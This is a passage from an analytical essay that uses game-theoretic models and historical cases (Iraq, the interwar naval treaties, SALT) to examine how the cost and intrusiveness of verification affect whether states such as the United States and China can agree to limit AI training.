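Sharing information about costs can sometimes help as much as lowering them. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the spiral cannot take hold if both governments know one side's preferences. Suppose costs again range from 1 to 5, and both states know that the first state's cost is 1.4. The first state will join if it is at least 47 percent confident that the second will. If the second state is sure that the first will join, it joins whenever its own cost is below 3, and there is a 50 percent chance of that. This is enough for the first state, so membership becomes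 possible even though no cost has fallen. A pilot inspection at one state's data centres, with the cost disclosed to both governments, might therefore improve the prospects for an agreement before engineers have made verification any cheaper.

### Ways to raise confidence

Promising restraint is an easy way to reassure a rival, but even a government that plans to arm wants its rival to hold back, so it has reason to make the same promise. Baliga and Sjöström cite Germany's 1935 agreement to limit its navy to 35 percent of the British fleet as an example of Hitler signing treaties he did not intend to respect. They nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk almost eliminates arms races, if governments determined to arm are rare enough.

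Communication works because governments differ in how much they value knowing what their rival will do. Fairly tough governments, which want to match their rival, speak aggressively. Peaceful governments speak softly, and so do the most aggressive ones, who hope to catch a rival unarmed. If both sides speak aggressively, each learns that the other is willing to match restraint, and neither arms. If both speak softly, the peaceful ones risk staying unarmed because fairly tough governments would have spoken aggressively, and few of the remaining governments are dangerous. If one speaks softly and the other aggressively, both arm.

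In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000), trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Accepting expensive inspections might be such a signal. Suppose a state that intends to comply would pay up to 3 points to join, and one that intends to cheat would pay up to 1. If inspections cost 2 points, only the state that intends to comply joins, so joining reveals its intentions. If they cost 0.5, both join, and joining reveals nothing. Cheaper verification could therefore remove this source of trust, and states would have to rely on the inspections themselves.

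A treaty's terms of entry can also reduce how much trust a state needs. If the treaty takes effect only once both states have ratified it, a state that ratifies alone loses only what it spent on preparation, because it isn't bound to restrain itself while its rival remains free. In Case A, if 0.5 of the 2 points for verification had to be spent before the treaty took effect, the state would risk 0.5 for a chance to gain 3. It would then need to be only 14 percent confident that the other state would join, instead of 67 percent.

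In Gan's game, neither state can join alone, but after joining, each must decide whether to pause without knowing whether the other will. With a 12-month response window and the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, 0.0319 findings per month, a state does best to pause only if it is certain that its rival will. At 0.04 findings per month, it needs to be 64 percent confident. At 0.0556, the most the states will pay for at the baseline cost, it needs to be 36 percent confident. If monitoring cost half as much, the states could afford this rate and keep half the gain from restraint.

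## What inspectors learn besides compliance

A state may refuse inspections even if they require no money or computing time, because they may reveal its weaknesses to a rival. Coe and Vaynman consider this security risk the main obstacle to arms control. If they are right, the third premise of the argument is usually false, and an investment that only made inspections cheaper would add few members to agreements.

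### Two requirements on a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state (the arming state) can arm and the other (the monitoring state) can respond. In each period, the monitoring state either offers terms for settling their disputes or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or building weapons of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in arms. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

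Without a deal, the arming state invests in weapons and keeps inspectors out because inspections would weaken it in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide its weapons programme, since its rival already knows about it in equilibrium. Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

A deal with inspections has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspections make cheating unprofitable:

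δ × [λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k.

The right-hand side represents the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm lowers the state's payoff by k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. The state gets N if it succeeds and P if its rival catches and punishes it. The discount factor δ is the value of a point in the next period relative to a point now.

The left-hand side is what a cheating state expects to lose. S is the surplus from the deal, the total value of a peaceful settlement minus what the two states would get between them if the deal collapsed. The cheat loses S if its attempt to arm succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious. If the attempt fails, inspectors detect it with probability τ, and the cheat loses S in that case too.

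The security requirement is that inspectors don't learn so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman's condition can be rearranged as

M + E ≤ V, where E = λN + (1 − λ)R − k/δ.

No division of the settlement can keep both states in the deal if M and E add up to more than V, the settlement's total value. M is what the monitoring state would get from a conflict if it could use everything its inspectors had learned. E is what the arming state would get by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm, with R as its payoff if the first attempt fails. More revealing inspections make the first requirement easier to meet, but they make this second requirement harder to meet because they raise M.

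Suppose each period of peace is worth 1 point and δ is 0.9, so V is 10. A conflict without inspections would give the monitoring state 5 points and the arming state 3. A newly armed state gets 7. An attempt to arm loses the state 0.5 points and succeeds half the time. If inspectors learn nothing else of value, they need to detect at least 44 percent of failed attempts. E is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.5/0.9, or 4.44. Subtracting E and the monitoring state's 5 points from V leaves 0.56 points. If inspections raise that state's conflict payoff by more than 0.56, there is no deal, even if inspectors detect every attempt.

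Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave the monitoring state no such advantage, some level of inspection would always support a deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

### What an investment would have to change

Coe and Vaynman leave resource cost out of the model. They concede that a high enough cost could prevent a deal on its own, but suspect this is rare.

Money spent on verification reduces the value of the settlement, so when the example includes this resource cost, the cost plus the advantage that inspections give the rival cannot exceed 0.56 points. Suppose inspectors detect 95 percent of failed attempts, and the arming state loses whatever the monitoring state gains from the inspectors' information.

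| Method of inspection | Resource cost | Advantage to the rival | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current method | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Free, but reveals as much | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Same price, but reveals little besides compliance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Same price, after the rival learns to infer more from the results | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No |

A method that proves compliance without revealing other secrets produces a deal even at the full resource cost, while making inspections free does not. Resource cost matters only when the security cost is already near the limit. For example, if inspections gave the rival an advantage of 0.4, cutting the resource cost from 0.2 to 0.1 would make a deal possible. The third premise may therefore hold for some states and methods, even if Coe and Vaynman are right about most.

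Investment in intelligence can also make inspectors unnecessary. In the example, the states would need inspections if satellites and other intelligence detected 30 percent of failed attempts. At 50 percent, they could agree without inspections, and the agreement would reveal nothing the rival could not already see. Coe and Vaynman suspect that better sensors and interception explain why states made most of their arms-control agreements after 1950.

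A third party could also inspect and report only whether the state had complied. But the states would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. The United States reportedly violated such an arrangement in Iraq, where its intelligence services penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection commission.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods with different weapons and governments. The arms races in these periods account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the stakes were high. But three chosen cases can't show how often the trade-off between transparency and security prevents agreements.

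**Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. American intelligence couldn't determine from outside whether the programmes had stopped. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and inspectors discovered most of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Inspections also threatened Saddam personally. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, where they could learn how his guards protected him. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. Almost all the obstructed visits involved such places, and in captured recordings his officials discuss the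 danger of admitting inspectors.

This evidence, largely from research by Gregory Koblentz, challenges the usual explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Koblentz found nothing to corroborate that explanation. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object that no inspections could have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group established this after the invasion at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country, so its success shows how much access was enough without showing that any government would have granted it. The claim that safer inspections would have prevented the war also assumes that Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power.

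Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was sure it would hear of any new battleship. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly convert civilian aircraft and factories to military use.

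Intrusive inspections had worked in Germany after its defeat, and France wanted them in any new agreement. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise in the Locarno treaty to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Officials stated these concerns in their governments' own documents, which are stronger evidence than an inference from the governments' behaviour.

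A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would also reveal more American secrets. In the first US-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American officials proposed inspecting a single missile factory, using a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones.

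The sensor is a good example of technology that lets inspectors check compliance without learning other secrets. But Soviet political leaders also concluded that their armed forces were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so the history doesn't show whether the sensor would have been enough without that change of mind.

Researchers also disagree about why the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in the early 1970s when similar negotiations to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but that the same rockets and sites were used for both space exploration and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos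 and launched spacecraft from separate sites on different rockets. If this change made the agreement possible, SALT I is weaker evidence for investing in sensors, although verification still required seeing the silos.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Technology that improves monitoring can make agreements less likely. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, gives three ways to judge its effect.

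One test of a monitoring technology is whether a state can use it without its rival's permission. Small satellites pass this test, and companies and universities own about 80 percent of the smallest kind. A government can use their pictures to prove a violation without exposing its own spy satellites. The pictures also make later inspections less harmful, because the location of a base that anyone can photograph is no longer secret.

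The second is demonstrable control, Vaynman's term for the monitoring state's ability to limit what a tool collects and prove to its rival that it has done so. Officials can choose which rooms a human inspector enters, but they can't stop her from looking around or erase what she remembers. A fixed camera is easier to limit because both sides can agree on its resolution and direction. A drone is harder to limit because it can change course to photograph something else.

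Proving that a tool is limited in what it can reveal may require the monitoring state to explain how it works, which can expose that state's own technology. Vaynman expects cameras and human inspectors to remain common because governments understand what they can reveal. She suggests that rivals develop new tools together. Even familiar tools can cause alarm. The Open Skies Treaty allowed reconnaissance flights with agreed sensors, but some Americans complained that Russia used the flights to study critical infrastructure, and the United States withdrew in 2020.

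If technology helps a state hide violations, its rival will demand more intrusive inspections, but if it helps the state hide secrets unrelated to the agreement, inspections become safer for that state. Many tools do both. A better cover for equipment, for example, can protect a lawful design or hide a banned one.

AI analysis does well on the first test and badly on the second. It can search more satellite images than human analysts could, which makes some inspections unnecessary. But a state that admits inspectors can no longer be sure which harmless-looking details a rival's software will combine into something useful. The last row of the table of inspection methods describes this case, in which inspectors collect the same data as before but the inspected state reveals more.

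### Where AI chips and data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe use distinguishability and integration to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. If the two uses look alike, states need more intrusive monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it for many purposes, an inspector checking one use is likely to learn about others.

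They apply these two measures to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed position over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few barriers to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology: almost no agreements |

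A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear technology is not closely integrated with the rest of a country's economy and military, so inspectors learn little at the plant about its tanks, aircraft or other industries. When West Germany negotiated over the NPT in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about wider military secrets.

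Satellites and spacecraft, by contrast, became more versatile in the 1970s, and the armed forces and companies came to depend on them. The superpowers then failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was unverifiable because other spacecraft could also attack satellites, and that the disclosures needed for cooperative monitoring might create an unacceptable risk.

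Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it. Their evidence is indirect. Only five technologies in their data fall into the zone, and the data exclude components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons in themselves.

A limit on training compute forbids any training run above the cap, whether military or civilian. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, but not military work from civilian work. How hard this is and the secrets at risk both depend on what they check.

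| What inspectors check | How easily they can tell | What else they may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Fairly easily, from its size and power supply | Little that satellites don't already show |
| How many chips it contains | Easily, once they are inside | How much computing the state could use in a crisis |
| What the chips are calculating | With difficulty, unless the operator cooperates | Companies' methods, and intelligence or military work on the same machines |

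A registry of sites might therefore avoid the dead zone, but checking the calculations run at those sites probably wouldn't. This is a problem for a cap on training, which needs both.

A technology's position can change, as it did for missiles. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal by Vaynman and Volpe for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would require military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running on distinct hardware. The equivalent for a compute limit would be chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. Governments could also reduce integration by moving secret military work out of commercial data centres. Inspectors could then enter those data centres with less risk of exposing military secrets, although the move might show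 a rival which remaining sites were worth attacking.

### Improvements that create new problems

AI verification could improve technically while agreement gets harder to reach. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, explains how this might happen in the War on the Rocks article on the 1963 test-ban dispute. He imagines that the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Requiring warning is a weaker demand than capping the size of runs, but monitors would have much the same difficulty checking how large a run is.

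To check a run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even summary reports could show when and how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, hiring records and publications. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better software, so a government has to consider what future analysis might reveal.

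Daley describes a loop that starts with this fear. A government restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the original fear. Better analytical software may help the rival detect violations from the restricted data, but it also makes the same data more revealing.

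Progress could backfire in this way, but the argument doesn't establish how likely that is. The loop would stop if a government accepted the remaining uncertainty, or if satellites supplied the missing evidence. Engineers strengthen the loop when they build software that extracts more from every signal, and weaken it when they build a device that gives the same assurance while reporting less.

Privacy-preserving verification, which tries to confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it, is an attempt at the second kind of progress. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Harack and colleagues think many agreements can be verified without speculative advances, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute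 verification* proposes equipment of this kind for use between rival states, which engineers could add to existing data centres. Its author calls it a working draft and invites specialists to find mistakes, so it isn't yet evidence that the equipment would work.

Daley accepts the aim and makes it a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile government. Cryptographic methods also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, or determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept.

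Compliance reports that are frequent and detailed enough to catch violations can also reveal lawful activity. If every data centre reported its compliance daily, a rival could follow the activity of each site. One yes-or-no answer a month for the whole country would reveal far less. A violation would go unreported for about two weeks on average, which is a small part of a 12-month response window. But after a "no", inspectors wouldn't know which site to visit, so they would have to ask for details, and every false alarm would expose the work of operators who had obeyed the limit.

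## When a state's interests cancel the effect

Even if inspections were free and revealed no secrets, a state that preferred an arms race to an agreement would not join. Inspections also would not deter cheating if the other side would not respond to a violation, or if a breakout would succeed before the other side could respond. Changing one payoff at a time shows where each of these limits lies.

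### A state that would rather race

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, each country accelerates, whatever the other does, if a better chance of reaching AGI first is worth more to it than c, the harm it expects from the added danger of catastrophe. Each has an even chance of arriving first whether both accelerate or both hold back, but if both accelerate, they also face the extra danger. Mutual restraint is therefore always worth c more to each country than a race, and neither would accept verification costs above c.

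A state can prefer racing only if the countries are unequal, a case that Abraham and colleagues leave to future research. To extend their payoffs to this case, suppose a state would win an open race with probability r but would have an even chance if both held back. It prefers the race if (r − 0.5)(A − B) is greater than c, where A is the value of arriving first and B the value of arriving second. Otherwise it will accept verification costs of up to c − (r − 0.5)(A − B). The table uses A = 10 and B = 2.

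| Chance of winning an open race | Highest acceptable verification cost if c = 1 | Highest acceptable verification cost if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | Refuses even at no cost | 0.6 |

If c is 1, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning gets 7.4 points from the race and 6 from restraint, so it would not join even if verification were free. If new evidence convinced it that c was 3, the race would be worth only 5.4 points and it would join. Research on the dangers of AI might therefore persuade such a state to join, even though research on inspection could not.

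How soon a government expects AGI also matters. In another version of the model, until AGI arrives, countries choose in every round whether to accelerate or hold back, and they earn points from ordinary progress in AI. If one accelerates, both accelerate from the next round on. Suppose each country earns 1 point per round while both hold back and 0.8 while both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. As before, A is 10 and B is 2. Suppose also that c is 1 and that a cautious country has a 25 percent chance of reaching AGI before a rival that accelerates.

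When verification is free and the rival learns of a violation after one round, a state's best choice depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, holding back is worth 15 points and cheating about 13, so restraint can last. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back is worth 7 points and cheating 7.15, so the state does slightly better by cheating. When AGI is that close, cheaper verification helps only if it also brings faster warning.

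Root is less hopeful about repeated play. In his models of the United States and China, it makes competition worse, as do preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. He finds that cooperation could become possible once the models include existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as those from misuse or AI that pursues unintended goals. But this cooperation would support nonproliferation, and two governments could agree to keep the technology from spreading without limiting their own training.

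### A threat nobody would carry out

A state that catches its rival cheating may decide not to respond. In Gan's game, it can restart its own development and race, or keep waiting. If it races, it gets (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) minus the cost of development, where p₂ is the probability of catastrophe when both states advance, Y is the value of surviving, Z is the value of strategic control, and χ (chi) is the state's share of that control. If it waits, it gets (1 − p₁)Y minus the lower cost of a pause, where p₁ is the probability of catastrophe when only one state advances. Racing is better if

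(1 − p₂) × χZ > k + (p₂ − p₁) × Y,

where k is the extra cost of development. The left side is the control that the state can expect to recover by racing. The right side is what racing costs it in money and added danger to its survival.

With Gan's baseline values, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the state restarts. If the risk in a race were 80 percent instead of 40, the left side would fall to 0.4, less than the extra cost of development alone (0.6). The state would keep waiting, and its rival would get the full payoff of a successful breakout even after inspectors caught it, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating, however little it cost.

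The next table varies only the risk in a race and holds Gan's other baseline values and his 12-month response window fixed. The threat to restart fails when that risk exceeds about 53 percent.

| Risk of catastrophe if both race | Highest cost per unit of monitoring both will accept |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8 |
| 30% | 31.3 |
| 40% (baseline) | 47.0 |
| 50% | 65.8 |
| 55% | No monitoring deters |

Fear of an arms race makes two states willing to give up more for an agreement, but if the fear grows too strong, neither would race to punish a violation. A campaign to convince governments of the danger could therefore help an agreement at first and later weaken the threat that keeps states in compliance.

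Gan chose his baseline risks to represent the stakes as governments see them. In the more dangerous scenario behind his model of AI development, a pause that both states keep for 36 months has a 2.3 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a race from the start has an 80 percent chance. At those risks, the leader would not at first respond to a breakout by restarting the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart it becomes credible. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the states would support the pause from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

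The opening date creates a problem because the research that makes the threat credible takes place during a pause that nothing yet enforces. The two governments would have to trust each other for six months, do the research beforehand, or find a penalty less dangerous than a race.

Gan also considers a milder case where a race carries a risk of 28 percent. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but the states gain less from avoiding a race, so they will accept only a lower verification cost. At the baseline cost, they would support the pause only until month 0.1, or about three days. Halving the cost extends this to month 5.3. By contrast, lower verification costs make no difference in the first six months of the more dangerous scenario.

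Sabotage is another possible penalty. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would disrupt any rival's bid for AI dominance by covertly interfering with training or physically damaging data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. Root finds that both states choose sabotage in his simplest model, but this doesn't make the threat an effective penalty. If a state will sabotage its rival whatever the rival does, the rival can't avoid sabotage by obeying a limit.

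### Rivals that are nearly equal

In Gan's baseline, the follower is only six months behind the leader but far weaker. Its own research achieves as much as the leader could with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the states can afford enough monitoring only if the response window is at least 6.89 months, so they never begin a pause. At half that cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and the agreement can start.

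The pause would not last long, because computing power would keep growing during it. Gan's formula for the window implies that the two states would stop supporting the pause around month 5. Halving the cost again would extend their support to about month 18.

If the two states have equally capable AI when they pause, any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead. The monitoring needed to deter cheating grows without limit as the response window shrinks to zero, so no finite amount of monitoring is enough if any lead is decisive. Deterrence becomes possible again if a cheat must build a lead of some months before it can exploit it. The table's dates for the nearly equal rivals at half the baseline cost come from Gan's formulas.

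| Rivals at the start of the pause | Response window (months) | Last month of support at the baseline cost | Last month of support at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak follower, six months behind | 12.0 | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| Equal computing power, six months behind | 4.4 | Never begins | 4.9 |
| Equal in both, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 | 26.2 |
| Equal in both, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never begins | 10.9 |
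| Equal in both, any lead is decisive | 0 | Never begins | Never begins |

Nobody has measured how large a lead in AI would be decisive, though the answer determines whether investment in verification can help equal rivals at all. If a government thinks a lead of a few weeks would let it disable its rival's defences, better verification may do little to persuade it to join an agreement. A government that expects new AI to take a year to affect military power is in a much better position to agree.

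Unequal stakes also shorten the time during which both states support the pause. In Gan's baseline, each state expects half of the control that follows a race. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from mutual restraint and be more tempted to break out. The last date on which both support the pause would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent it would be month 2.9, but halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about month 25.

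Restrictions on chip exports could have opposing effects on deterrence. Gan estimates that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens that time to 14.9 months, so protecting algorithms may help more than restricting chips. A longer catch-up time makes the follower easier to deter. But if the restrictions convince the follower that it would lose a race, it expects a smaller share of control, and a breakout becomes more tempting. Gan doesn't estimate which effect would be larger.

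### Treaties that bind only one side

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that a treaty would restrain the United States and leave China free. They argue that American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its developers ignored the rules. They also think China wants an agreement because it is behind in leading AI models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and access to American models.

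In Gan's payoffs, a state that obeys an unverified treaty while its rival cheats gets 0.6, compared with 1.0 in a race. A government that couldn't cheat would therefore be right to refuse such a treaty. But it would join a verified one at the baseline cost, because monitoring deters the rival and leaves the government with 1.64. Cheaper verification is therefore more valuable to a law-abiding state when its rival would otherwise cheat.

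American law could even make a verified agreement more secure. One danger in Gan's game is that both states join and then cheat because each expects the other to. If American law reliably held American companies to the limit, China would have no reason to expect the United States to cheat, and obeying would be China's best choice with slightly more than the minimum monitoring.

China may doubt that reliability. In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. American courts might enforce a treaty against private laboratories and still never learn of a secret government programme.

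Dodge and Hochberg raise a more serious objection, that verification cannot work. They argue that inspectors cannot count or cap computing time, model weights, talent or electricity. They point to restricted chips that smugglers allegedly diverted through Singapore, and to Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Those cases show that a chip registry could have gaps, but not what inspectors could find inside Chinese data centres, because export controls give inspectors no right to enter them. Dodge and Hochberg say that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains their argument, and that they edited it.

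Dodge and Hochberg's best historical example is about enforcement. They write that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to act. Better inspections would not have helped. This is the empty threat in Gan's game, although democracies between the wars may have failed to respond for reasons his payoffs leave out, such as public opposition to rearming.

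### Why a leader might refuse, and how a quick exit helps

The claim that a slowdown favours the state that is behind is easier to test with Aarne and Petrie's own model. They give the agreement a value of 1 and winning the race a higher value, W. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state prefers the agreement if

W × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) < 1.

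If W is 1.5 and the risk is 10 percent, a state prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 74 percent. A leader with an 80 percent chance would get 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse the agreement even if verification cost nothing. It would join if it thought the risk was above about 17 percent, or if its rival offered concessions worth more than 0.08. Aarne and Petrie suggest such concessions to attract a reluctant leader.

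The result depends on how much a state values winning. If the value of winning, W, is 2 and the risk remains 10 percent, a 56 percent chance of winning is enough to make racing attractive. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a government would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 68 percent.

A leader may also stay out because verification would alert its rival to any violation, reducing what the leader could gain by breaking the agreement later. If prompt warning cut the leader's chance of winning after a breakout from 80 to 65 percent, breaking out would be worth 0.88 instead of 1.08. A government sure of its own compliance would lose nothing by giving up this option, but one that doubted its successors' intentions, or its rival's, might want to keep it.

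Giving up the option to withdraw suddenly also makes the agreement stable. Aarne and Petrie compare two uses of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor attached to an AI chip. The processor could simply prove what the chip had been doing. Each state could then abandon the limit as soon as it learned of a violation, so whoever cheated first would gain only a short head start. Alternatively, the processor could block forbidden computations. That would prevent a sudden withdrawal, but if one state secretly found a way around the block, its rival's chips would remain restricted while engineers looked for a way to free them.

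They conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, because it keeps a cheater's chance of winning closer to 50 percent. The exception would be a breakout that could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone could leave the agreement. They did not find such a breakout plausible as of April 2025.

The argument depends on the injured state leaving the agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume it will, and in their model it has nothing to lose by leaving, since defeat is as bad as catastrophe. Suppose instead that catastrophe is worth 0, defeat 0.3 and winning 1.5, and that the injured state would win a resumed race 40 percent of the time. If that race carried an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, leaving would be worth 0.16. Continuing to obey would be worth 0.24 if the risk with only one state advancing were 20 percent. The injured state would therefore stay in the agreement after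 its rival broke it, and a rival that expected this would not be deterred by the risk of discovery.

The treaty also has to let states leave quickly. Finke's suggested four months' notice would take up most of the 4.4-month window between rivals with equal computing power. With Gan's weaker follower and baseline monitoring cost, a four-month delay would end support for the pause around month 4 instead of month 18.9. A treaty could avoid this by letting a state suspend its obligations as soon as inspectors confirmed a violation, and requiring notice only when a state withdraws without a confirmed violation.

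### What the two governments have said

American statements about AI have mostly emphasized winning. Dodge and Hochberg quote Vice President Vance telling the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, Trump also expressed reluctance to add guardrails.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the plan mainly proposes international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. A government could want all of these without accepting a limit on its own training runs.

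These are stated positions, and several different payoffs could lie behind each of them.

| Stated position | Payoff it might reflect | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The United States intends to win the race | It prefers a race to mutual restraint | It prefers mutual restraint but expects China to race |
| The United States is reluctant to add guardrails | It thinks the added danger is small | It would accept limits that also bound China |
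| China wants international cooperation on AI | It thinks a race is dangerous | It wants technology, or wants to slow the leader |
| Both governments want to keep talking | Each sees some gain from restraint | Talking costs little and commits them to nothing |

Dodge and Hochberg are confident that China intends to cheat. They cite China's record on trade agreements and a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025. That conduct suggests that China's government breaks rules when it expects to gain, as every state in Gan's game does. It doesn't show that China would break a limit if inspectors were likely enough to catch it and the United States was ready to respond.

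American talk of winning counts against the argument's premise that each state prefers restraint to a race, but it also makes the threat to resume a race more believable. If China believed what *Winning the Race* says, it would expect the United States to respond to a violation by racing again.

The two countries may also value finishing first differently. Abraham and colleagues cite commentary suggesting that the United States focuses on building the most advanced models, while China may care more about using existing ones widely. If so, finishing second is worth relatively more to China, so it has less reason to race. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a guest essay by former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and a newspaper article. Chinese leaders could also change their minds if they came to expect a decisive military advantage from AGI.

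A government would reveal more about its payoffs by naming the limits and inspections it would accept if its rival accepted the same ones. Neither the dialogue the two countries announced in September 2026 nor their November understanding on human control of military decisions contains such an offer.

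## Agreements with many members

If the United States and China limited their AI training, every other country would be safer without having promised anything or admitted inspectors. An agreement among many states can go ahead without a government that refuses to join, and that government still benefits. Members also benefit when more states join, because they can share the fixed cost of one inspectorate.

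Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental treaties, where a country that keeps polluting still benefits when others clean the air. Because no court can force a state to keep to a treaty, Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for agreements that hold without outside enforcement. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco had taken a similar approach a year earlier. An agreement is self-enforcing, or stable, if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first used this test on cartels.

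### Why a cheaper agreement can have fewer members

Suppose ten identical states can train dangerous AI. Each state that restrains itself gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 point (b). It loses 4 points through restraint (c) and another 1.5 through verification (v). These values are illustrative. A state that restrained itself alone would lose 5.5 points and gain only 1, so no state does.

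If k states restrain themselves together, each member gets kb − c − v and each outsider gets kb. The members do at least as well as they would without an agreement if

kb ≥ c + v.

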